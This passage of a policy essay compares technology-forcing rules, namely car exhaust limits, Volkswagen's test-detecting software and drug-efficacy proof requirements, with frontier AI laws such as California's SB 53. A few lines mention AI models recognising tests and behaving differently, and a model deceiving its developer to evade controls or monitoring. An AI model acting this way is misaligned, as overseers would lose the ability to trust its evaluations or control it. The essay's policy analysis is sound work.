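The court then reasoned that an unnecessary one-year delay would do little environmental harm, because the rules for 1974 cars already required large reductions, while wrongly refusing the delay could do grave economic damage. George Allen, an EPA official, had taken the opposite view, arguing that the agency could later correct a wrong refusal by relaxing the standard but probably could not correct a wrongly granted delay.

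Leventhal replied that relaxing the standard late would punish the most successful company. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If GM failed to meet the standard, the government would probably lower it to what GM could achieve, after Ford had already tooled up to build cars that performed worse because they were cleaner. This is the danger of postponement in the two-firm game. Because the industry supported about one US job in seven, Leventhal also thought the government would "undoubtedly" never use its power to shut it down.

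In February 1973 the court sent the case back to the EPA, which granted the one-year delay in April. But the EPA also set interim limits for 1975 that were about half those for 1974 models, and stricter ones for California. Dexter says the agency chose these limits to push carmakers towards converters.

### The 1975 catalysts and the later delays

Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 standards for several years. They failed, partly because other carmakers undermined their case. Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. GM told Congress that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to offset their $150 price, since engineers could again tune engines for efficiency if converters cleaned the exhaust. GM had an interest in saying so, because its cars had the worst fuel economy of any US carmaker's and it had spent perhaps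 $215 million on converters.

GM put catalytic converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75% and Ford on 70%. Converters also needed different fuel, and *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that the EPA introduced rules in 1974 requiring unleaded petrol in new cars that had them. The government thus removed the obstacle of leaded petrol, which had seemed immovable to the industry's researchers in 1957.

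Congress further postponed the full limits in 1974. The EPA postponed them again in 1975 because it feared that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, but they did not. In 1977 Congress set a new timetable and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram. The table shows the original limits, the model years in which they took effect, and the emissions of a Volvo that California tested in 1976.

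| Pollutant | 1970 limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Took effect | Volvo in 1976, grams per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 0.20 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 2.8 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994–96 | 0.17 |

### The three-way catalyst

Nitrogen oxides were the hardest of the three pollutants to control. They form when fuel burns at very high temperatures, but hot, complete combustion also keeps the other two low. Carmakers had been cooling the combustion by feeding some exhaust back into the engine, which reduced power and wasted fuel.

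A catalyst containing rhodium can split nitrogen oxides into harmless nitrogen and oxygen. It was hard to make one converter treat all three pollutants because hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide need oxygen to burn, while nitrogen oxides break down well only when there is little oxygen to spare. All three reactions work together only when the engine takes in about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. A little more air leaves nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and a little more fuel leaves the other two.

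No ordinary carburettor could hold the mixture of air and fuel steady enough for the catalyst. The solution was a feedback loop in which a sensor measured the oxygen left in the exhaust and a small computer adjusted the mixture. Engelhard made the catalyst, and the German company Bosch made the sensor, the electronics and the fuel injection. Volvo and Saab put the system in their cars.

In June 1976 California's air regulator announced that a Volvo with this system had met all the original limits of the 1970 Act, even after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. It also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states. Congress was then debating whether to delay the full limits until 1985 and perhaps drop the nitrogen oxide limit. Critics pointed out that California's test was easier than the EPA's, that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles and that rhodium was scarce.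 The system had also been tried only on a four-cylinder engine. Still, a GM vice president had called it "a theoretical possibility" only a year earlier. GM and Ford introduced their own versions in 1977.

Dexter explains why outsiders developed the core of the system. Making a converter is mainly a problem in chemistry and precious metals, which catalyst companies understood better than carmakers did. Those companies sold no other car parts, so a successful converter would open a huge market without threatening their existing products. The big carmakers had billions of dollars invested in their existing engines. But rising costs in Sweden were making Volvos and Saabs expensive in the United States, so their makers needed a selling point. As small foreign firms, Volvo and Saab also had little hope of persuading Congress to relax the rules.

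The 1970 Clean Air Act worked partly because it created a market for companies it did not regulate, such as makers of catalytic converters. Carmakers might have agreed among themselves to go slowly, but they could not stop a precious-metals firm from telling the EPA what its converter could do.

### How much the mandate caused

In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) looked for the law's effect in patents and interviewed experts who had worked on the technology. They found 2,098 successful patent applications for car emission controls from 1970 to 1998. Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. It rose again around 1990, when Congress next tightened the limits.

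Lee and colleagues measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of emission-control devices. Stricter rules were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, for both carmakers and suppliers, even after adjusting for the overall number of car patents. In 1978–81, just after Congress had postponed the full limits, the relationship was weakly negative. They suggest that the delay reduced the pressure to invent.

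This timing is suggestive, but there were only two bursts of regulation, and every firm faced the same federal law. The cost of the devices is also an imperfect measure of strictness, because it depends on what engineers had invented. Jacobsen and colleagues have better evidence on emissions themselves. They compared California with other states, and cars with light trucks, which had to meet different limits at different times. They attribute 50–100% of the fall in emissions per mile to the standards.

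For power plants, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) found in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* that regulation did more than public research spending to stimulate invention in sulphur dioxide controls. Companies began inventing once they expected a rule, before it was in place.

Technology-forcing worked much less well for car safety, despite involving the same industry and rules from the same years. In 1970 the US government ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically, in practice with airbags, from July 1973. The rule had an agreed test, which measured the forces on a dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, but officials repeatedly delayed and rewrote the rule. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s.

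David Gerard and Lester Lave studied the emissions case in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) and compared it with car safety in *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007). They argue that how officials implement a technology-forcing rule strongly affects which technologies emerge and spread. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarise an earlier version of the argument, which centres on whether a regulator's deadlines are credible. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had good reason to keep lobbying it. The EPA needed an Act of Congress for any long delay, which made its deadlines harder to fight.

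Lee and the other two researchers think this explanation pays too little attention to the technology. A company may have a working airbag or converter long before it has a reliable system, especially if carmakers and suppliers have to develop the parts together. Both explanations could be right. Credibility also can't fully explain what happened with emissions, since Congress delayed the limits more than once.

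### The costs and the critics

The early controls made cars more expensive, less fuel-efficient and worse to drive. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that the systems planned for 1975 could use up to 12% more fuel than 1973 prototypes, mainly because of the nitrogen oxide controls. Cars stalled when cold and hesitated when the driver accelerated. The first converters added about $110 to the price of a car, and the EPA later put the cost of the full 90% reduction at about $746.

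The critics' best argument is that the standards apply only to new cars. If a rule makes new cars more expensive or less pleasant to drive, people keep their old ones longer. Leventhal warned in 1973 that this might increase total pollution. Jacobsen and colleagues find that cars more than 10–15 years old now produce most of the pollution, and that higher registration fees for dirty vehicles would bring larger gains than tighter standards. They conclude that the standards reduced pollution effectively, but not as cheaply as possible.

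Economists usually prefer a tax on pollution because it lets those who can cut pollution most cheaply cut the most. But a tax on exhaust would require officials to measure what each car emits in use, and Jacobsen and colleagues believe no government has tried it. For the 1970s, the relevant comparison is probably between an imperfect standard and a weaker one. Their estimate that benefits were 10 to 15 times the costs covers only the standards of the 2000s and 2010s, when catalytic converters were already a mature technology, so it doesn't show whether the first deadlines were worth their costs.

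Another complaint is that the Act entrenched the ordinary petrol engine. Many experts in the early 1970s believed that only a different kind of engine could solve the problem, and Congress had expected the industry to look for one. Instead, the industry put most of its effort into cleaning up the exhaust. Honda's engine and a fuel-saving "lean-burn" design from Chrysler never spread to other companies, and Dexter asked in 1979 whether the converter's success was holding back something better. The 99% reduction in the three regulated pollutants suggests that keeping the petrol engine mattered little for them, but it mattered more for carbon dioxide, which no converter can remove.

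### Two mandates that fell short

In September 1990, California's air regulator ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice, this meant battery cars. GM had shown a promising electric prototype that January, and the production version, the EV1, followed in 1996. But it had two seats and a range of less than 100 miles, and GM leased only about 1,100 of them.

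In 1996, the regulator dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. Later revisions let companies earn much of their credit from hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Battery cars reached the mass market only after 2010, with lithium-ion cells that electronics companies had first developed for camcorders and laptops. By 2023, plug-in cars made up about a quarter of new car sales in California. Supporters can fairly say that the mandate kept engineers working on electric cars and later gave Tesla valuable credits to sell, but its deadline was more than a decade too early.

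A 2007 US law set quotas for cellulosic biofuel, which is made from straw, wood chips and other inedible plant matter. It required refiners to blend 100 million gallons into the fuel supply in 2010, rising to 16 billion by 2022. Producers made almost none, and fell short even after the EPA cut the 2010 quota by more than 90%. The EPA kept setting optimistic targets until 2013, when the appeals court that had decided the car case ruled that it must try to predict production accurately. The court objected that the EPA was penalising refiners for the fuel producers' failures. In 2022 the quota was 630 million gallons, and most of what counted towards it was gas from landfills and similar sources.

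| Mandate | The technique when the rule was made | Possible suppliers | Who paid for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits, 1970 | Converters worked, but lead ruined them | Several catalyst and electronics companies | Carmakers, who could lose the right to sell new models |
| Zero-emission cars, 1990 | Battery cars ran, at high cost and with a short range | Few makers of suitable batteries | Carmakers, but the regulator could relax its own rule |
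| Cellulosic biofuel, 2007 | Worked in laboratories and small plants | Many start-ups, none producing at scale | Refiners, who did not make the fuel |

How close the technology was to a working product seems to have mattered most. By 1972 one test car had met the 1975 limits, and the remaining problems were durability and lead. In 1990 battery cars needed a different kind of cell, and its price then had to fall by roughly 90%. The biofuel case shows that having many possible suppliers is not enough if none of them can produce at a reasonable cost.

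The penalties also differed. California's regulator could weaken the zero-emission rule by a vote of its own board, and the US safety agency could also weaken its airbag rule. The biofuel penalty was real but fell on companies that could do little about the problem. The rules also depended on buyers to different degrees. Most drivers never think about the converter under their car, but a battery car with a range of 80 miles is a different product that buyers have to want.

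### Volkswagen and the product that recognises the test

A technology-forcing standard rewards a company for passing a test, so a company can get around it with a product that behaves differently during the test. The US exhaust test fixes the car's speed at every second of a 30-minute run on rollers, which makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that did not turn while the wheels did. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

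The official test missed this, but researchers at West Virginia University found it by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the company paid $22 billion over the scandal. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines had already agreed to a US settlement worth about $1 billion over software that relaxed emissions controls on the motorway.

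The researchers could catch Volkswagen because cars emit nitrogen oxides whether or not they are being officially tested. Regulators have since relied more on road tests and roadside sensors, which Jacobsen and colleagues say experts consider immune to software that detects official tests. AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem, but they emit nothing like exhaust gas that outsiders could sample.

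### Preconditions

The exhaust standard had advantages that a regulator can't take for granted. Officials could measure the harmful substance itself, in grams, as it left the car. There was also an official test cycle, although not everyone followed it. The EPA had to convert much of the carmakers' 1972 data from other procedures, Ford complained that Engelhard had departed from the required driving cycle, and California tested the Volvo by its own procedure, which critics considered easier. Even so, all of them were arguing about grams per mile, and a model had to pass the official test before it could go on sale.

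Society could also withstand the harm from failure in the meantime. Smog kills people, so the delays did harm, and Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that introducing the standards of the 2000s a year earlier would have been worth $20–30 billion. But the harm from a missed deadline grew gradually with each year's new cars, and the government could still reduce it later by tightening the rules. A technology-forcing standard is much less suitable for a product whose first failure could be catastrophic, because firms may keep selling it while they look for a solution.

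Finally, the deadline could move. A fixed deadline would have forced Congress to choose between closing the car industry and repealing the Act. Leventhal argued that a limited "safety valve" lets a government enforce the rest of a strict rule more firmly. Johnson and most other historians credit the pressure of the standards for the new technology, so the limits on any delay were important. Under the 1970 Act, the EPA could grant only one extra year, companies had to show good faith, and the interim limits still required most of them to fit converters. California's zero-emission rule allowed much more leeway, and for years carmakers needed to sell hardly any battery cars.

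These lessons come from a handful of cases, most of which writers on technology-forcing chose because they were famous. They keep citing the catalytic converter, power-plant scrubbers and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, all of which worked. Nobody has a full list of the mandates that governments announced and quietly withdrew, so the success rate is unknown. Even Dexter, who admired the outcome, attributed it to "a fortuitous mix of circumstances", including labour costs in Sweden.

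It is also too easy in hindsight to say which techniques were close to ready. In 1975 a senior GM executive thought the three-way catalyst was barely more than a theory, but it passed California's test the next year. In 1990 GM's own prototype suggested that the electric car was nearly ready, but it took another two decades. A regulator who had trusted the industry's signals would have been too pessimistic about the catalyst and too optimistic about the electric car.

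## Drug trials: demanding proof while the method of proof was still forming

In 1962 Congress ordered drug companies to prove that their medicines worked. It had no agreed measure for this, whereas carmakers and officials in the 1970s agreed to measure exhaust in grams per mile. The randomised trial was a good way to test a drug, but it had become prominent only 14 years earlier and many researchers did not use it. The law also did not say exactly what would count as a proper test. Of the historical cases, this is the closest to a demand that AI developers prove their models safe.

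### From labels to proof

US drug law began with a disclosure rule. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 made manufacturers name certain dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, on the label. Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the labeling requirement alone led many manufacturers to drop many of these ingredients. But in 1911, in a case about "Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer", the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not prohibit false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress responded by banning such claims, but only if the seller intended to defraud.

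That test protected Banbar, a diabetes remedy made from milk sugar and a plant called horsetail, which some diabetics took instead of insulin. When the government took the maker to court in the 1930s, he produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates for the customers who had written them. The maker still won, because the court found that he had not meant to deceive anyone.

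In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law did not specify the tests, and a company could start selling after 60 days if officials did not respond. Companies did not have to show that a drug worked, although officials considered this when they judged safety, according to *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*.

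Senate hearings around 1960 showed that the evidence for a drug's efficacy was usually weak. The FDA's chief lawyer later recalled that companies gave doctors free samples and received letters saying that eight patients had tried the drug and all got along fine. Reform stalled until thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, turned out to cause severe birth defects. Congress then passed the 1962 amendments almost immediately.

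The new efficacy rule had little to do with that disaster, since thalidomide's problem was safety, not efficacy. The Cato Institute (2024) notes that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm came to light, and quotes two drug researchers who believe the amendments would not have kept it off the market.

Companies now had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug would do what its label claimed, and wait for explicit approval. The law defined this evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, but did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled". Junod reports that the industry agreed to the phrase without appreciating its importance. A government lawyer saw immediately that it "gives us all kinds of power".

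### The young randomised trial

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to receive the drug or not. Suppose a drug does nothing, and 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover anyway. A hopeful doctor gives it to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, and leaves 20 mild and 80 severe cases untreated. Then 72 of the treated patients recover, compared with 48 of the untreated ones, and the drug looks very effective. If the doctor assigns patients by coin toss instead, the two groups will have roughly the same mix of cases and the apparent benefit will mostly disappear.

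*The Impact of Randomized Clinical Trials on Health Policy and Medical Practice* (Gelband, 1983) describes a 1931 tuberculosis trial in which researchers flipped a coin to decide which of two matched groups to treat. Austin Bradford Hill's trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948, made the method famous. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, which made it easier to justify choosing patients by chance. In 1951, one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

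In the early 1960s, researchers at other government agencies knew more about good trials than the FDA's own staff did. For years after the amendments passed, companies had little guidance except the FDA's letters explaining why it had rejected an application.

The FDA first wrote down what it considered an adequate study in September 1969. A federal court struck the rules down because the agency had issued them without giving the public a chance to comment, and it reissued them in May 1970. Researchers had to state the study's aim, assign patients in a way that minimised bias, explain how they measured results and include a comparison. They could compare the drug with no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment or, for diseases with a predictable course, records of past patients. Uncontrolled studies could support a claim but not establish it.

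The drug companies' trade association largely accepted these principles for future drugs. It objected to applying them to medicines already on sale, partly because there were too few investigators to test them all. It also argued that Congress had meant to allow any drug that a substantial number of experts believed in. The federal district court in Delaware rejected these arguments in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). It called the criteria minimal and warned that a study could meet them all and still be invalid. The Supreme Court noted in a 1973 opinion that nobody disputed the scientific principles behind the rules.

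The demand for proof improved the method of proof. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the older studies "inadequate beyond belief". By the end of the decade, the agency had worked with outside experts on detailed guidelines for nearly 30 classes of drugs, and companies were submitting much better trials. But leading researchers already trusted this trial design before the law made companies use it.

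### The Drug Efficacy Study

The amendments also covered medicines that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. In *The Drug Efficacy Study*, the Academy describes how 180 specialists in thirty panels judged each claim for each drug separately, using evidence from the makers, the FDA's files and the medical literature. According to the Academy's copy of the *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*, makers had 60 days to send their best data, including about five to ten key references.

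The panels judged about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and rated only 434 drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. But they rated only about 7% of the drugs ineffective, either alone or as a fixed combination, according to the Delaware court. They rated most of the others "probably" or "possibly" effective, or effective for some of their claimed uses.

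When a panel found no good trial, it could not tell whether the drug was ineffective or had just not been tested properly. The FDA eventually removed more than 1,000 products it considered ineffective, and a few of them may have worked. Still, the study is strong evidence that sellers' claims had not reliably reflected what was known about their drugs.

Wide use was also poor evidence that a drug worked. Upjohn had sold Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, since 1957. The company said that 23,000 US doctors regularly prescribed its Panalba products and that patients had received prescriptions for more than 750 million doses. The panels rated Panalba ineffective as a fixed combination, meaning that they saw no substantial reason to believe each ingredient added to the effect. One of the two antibiotics also often caused rashes and liver trouble. *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969) presented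 the affair as a possible conflict between commercial and therapeutic goals.

Upjohn sent the FDA 54 documents to defend Panalba, many of them testimonials. The Sixth Circuit examined the documents in *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch* (1970) and found no adequate trial among them. It upheld the ban more than seven years after Congress first demanded proof.

Many drugs with doubtful ratings stayed on sale while their makers looked for better evidence. The FDA's rule on *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising* required companies to print the ratings in a prominent box, so doctors could see that a use was only "possibly" effective. Companies could not turn the disclosure into boilerplate, because independent experts had made the judgement and the regulation prescribed the wording and minimum type size.

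### The price of waiting for proof

Trials take time and money, and a company may abandon a good drug to avoid the expense. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman weighed the loss of such drugs against the benefit of selling fewer ineffective ones, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains. His figures show a steep fall in new drugs after 1962. A "new chemical entity" is a drug with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Most of the other new drugs were new combinations or versions of existing ones.

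| Years | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

The number of new chemical entities fell by about 60%, compared with nearly 70% for other new products. If the law had stopped only trivial products, new chemical entities should have fallen less. Peltzman concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

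That conclusion depends on how many of the earlier drugs had been worthless. Peltzman thought few had been. He reasoned that doctors would learn from experience which drugs failed, so sales of useless ones should have dropped off, and he saw little sign of this. Panalba is a problem for this argument, since doctors kept prescribing it for twelve years. A doctor learns little about a drug from a patient's recovery if the patient was likely to recover from the infection anyway.

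The pharmacologist William Wardell added the "drug lag" argument in the early 1970s, showing that many medicines reached British patients years before they reached Americans. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In 1975 its maker withdrew it from general use because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. The American delay probably still led to avoidable deaths, because other drugs in the same family proved very valuable.

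Defenders of the law replied that it was not the only cause of the decline. Minor new products were already becoming less common before 1962, thalidomide had made companies more cautious, and research productivity also fell in Britain, though less steeply. FDA officials argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. These replies have some merit, but the drop in new chemical entities was so sudden that the law probably caused a good part of it.

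Delay is also easier to ignore than harm, because a patient injured by a bad drug can testify to Congress, but someone who died waiting for a good one usually never knew it existed. According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute website, attempts to measure over-protection met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers. The lag behind Europe has since largely closed, partly because Congress let the FDA charge companies fees from 1992 and hire more reviewers. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The companies still ran randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so regulators saved time in that case without giving up the demand for proof.

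### Registering trials and publishing results

Researchers who must prove that a drug works can still choose which results to show the public. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 64%, and a researcher who picks the main outcome after seeing the results can publish that one. Companies and universities could also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Goldacre (2015) writes in *How to Get All Trials Reported* that methods and results are routinely withheld.

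In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers state their main outcome. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and also required researchers to post summary results, normally within a year of finishing data collection for the main outcome. Most studies in the registry fall outside that law. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists early-stage (phase 1) drug trials and observational studies among the exemptions.

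Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements that a US government institute funded. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so without registration the success rate might have stayed about the same.

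Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations for the drop. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so they had not switched to tougher comparisons. Most also had industry support, which should have pushed results the other way. But registration began for every trial in the sample at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused the drop. Better routine care, for example, may have left new drugs less room to help. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened, so many of these researchers must have registered a trial that was already under way.

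Very large trials often fail to show a benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably explains some of the change that Kaplan and Irvin found, but their comparison cannot show how much.

Compliance with the duty to post results has been patchy. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported on 4,209 trials that were due to post results under the 2007 law. Researchers had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. The FDA could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day, but had not fined anyone. As *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* notes, the FDA could not enforce the duty until it adopted a further rule in 2016.

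Later figures are not much better, although they include trials that the law doesn't cover. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted results in the registry for 46%. They had reported results for 81% within five years if journal articles and conference abstracts are also counted.

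The legal duty still seems to matter. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of trials due by October 2020 had no results in the registry, and almost none of those trials were covered by the US law. Some had probably reported elsewhere, so the comparison with DeVito and colleagues' 64% is rough.

Registration discloses practices, but unlike most company reports, it commits researchers to a specific plan that readers can later compare with the result. Someone has to make that comparison, as Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) did for late-stage trials in leading journals in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*. They found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. An AI developer could likewise register its dangerous-capability tests, and the scores that would stop a release,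 before running the tests.

### An FDA for AI?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered whether an agency could license frontier models in the same way. They used the term "approval regulation" for licensing that depends at least partly on required experiments. They doubted that simply copying drug approval would work, because the product is hard to define, several companies may share responsibility for it, its harms can spread beyond the user, and some of those harms are too uncertain to estimate. They thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce some of these problems.

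*Certified Safe* (2024) builds on that paper and is more favourable. It proposes two approvals for the largest projects, one before training and one before deployment. The approval before training matters because a dangerous model, unlike an untested drug in storage, could do damage inside the company that built it. *Certified Safe* also treats reliable experiments as one of the main difficulties, and recommends several preparatory steps before approval regulation applies to frontier models. A bill since introduced in Congress would require approval before an advanced model's release.

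The comparison with drugs is weakest where a drug trial relies on a fixed product. The 1970 rules required a test drug to be standardised in identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form. A regulator could precisely identify one version of an AI model, but the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the safeguards around it. The developer can change all of these overnight. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, other people can retrain it.

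A drug also comes with a list of uses, which let the Academy's panels judge one claim at a time. Doctors prescribe drugs for other purposes too, so the list never covered everything. A general AI model has no list of uses, and no developer would put the worst ones on a label. Approval is easier when an AI product has a narrow purpose. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA has authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI.

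Drug companies usually test a drug on 20 to 80 people, then a few hundred, then up to several thousand. AI developers can similarly release a model to a small group of users first, which catches common failures. But if 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, researchers can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about one in 1,000. A trial of that size would very likely miss a catastrophe that happens once in a million uses. A drug's side effects also fall mostly on the people who take it, while an AI model used by one volunteer could help to harm thousands of others.

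AI developers can test a model with and without a new safeguard on the same tasks, more cheaply than any drug company could run a trial, but they have difficulty knowing what to measure. Drug researchers often faced a similar problem and used "surrogate endpoints", such as lower cholesterol in place of fewer heart attacks. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed certain drugs to heart patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, published in 1991, found that these drugs increased deaths. A benchmark score is likewise a surrogate for safety in real use, and nobody has yet established how well most benchmarks predict that safety.

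Blinding, which hides from patients whether a pill is real, is also harder with models that can recognise a test.

Congress could leave "adequate" undefined in 1962 because experts already agreed on what a good drug trial looked like. An AI law that used the word today would have no such agreement to rely on. A more modest law could copy the Drug Efficacy Study by having independent panels judge each of a developer's safety claims separately. The developer would then have to print the panel's verdict next to the claim, even if it was only "possibly effective".

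## What frontier AI reporting laws require

Lawmakers have so far mostly required frontier AI developers to write a safety plan, publish it and report the worst accidents, rather than prove that their models are safe. As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only state law of this kind in force. New York's and Illinois's laws start to apply in January 2027, with Illinois's taking effect in stages. The EU's requirements have applied since August 2025.

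### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, as enacted, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

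The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

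A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models that it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

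With each new model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card.

Other information goes only to the government. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must keep these summaries confidential. From January 2027 it must also produce a yearly report that aggregates information on safety incidents and leaves out the companies' names. The report may help lawmakers decide what to do next, but it can't push companies to compete on safety, because customers and rivals won't know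 which company had an incident.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
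- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last type of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thieves had not yet used them to hurt anyone, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce early warnings.

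Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

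Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law calls large. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so one that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under that clause. Enforcement may depend heavily on the employees who assess or manage these risks, because they are the most likely to notice that a company has ignored its own framework. The law protects them if they report a violation.

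### A plan that the developer writes and must follow

SB 53 is a disclosure rule because developers must publish their frameworks and test summaries. It is also a management-based rule because a large developer must write, implement and comply with its framework, and can be fined if it doesn't.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to release a model that scores above 60% on a test of bioweapons knowledge unless a particular safeguard is in place. Another writes only that it "considers test results when making release decisions". Each then releases a model that scores 65%, without the safeguard. The Attorney General can fine the first developer for breaking its promise, but probably not the second, which never made one. Developers therefore have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

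The first developer could also avoid breaking its own rule by raising its threshold to 70% on Monday, releasing the model on Tuesday and publishing its justification up to 30 days later. The text does not require the justification to be good. Outsiders could at least see that the company had relaxed its rule shortly before a release, and might ask why.

A developer can also reduce what it has to report by planning fewer tests. The model reports summarise assessments made under the company's own framework, so a framework that calls for few assessments leads to a short report. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it does not set a minimum number of assessments or require a particular test.

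For the leading companies, the duty to follow their frameworks is probably a bigger change than the duty to publish them. The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked embarrassment, and now it also risks a lawsuit from the state. That risk helps a company's safety team argue for following the framework, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove firm commitments from the next version.

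### New York, Illinois and the European Union

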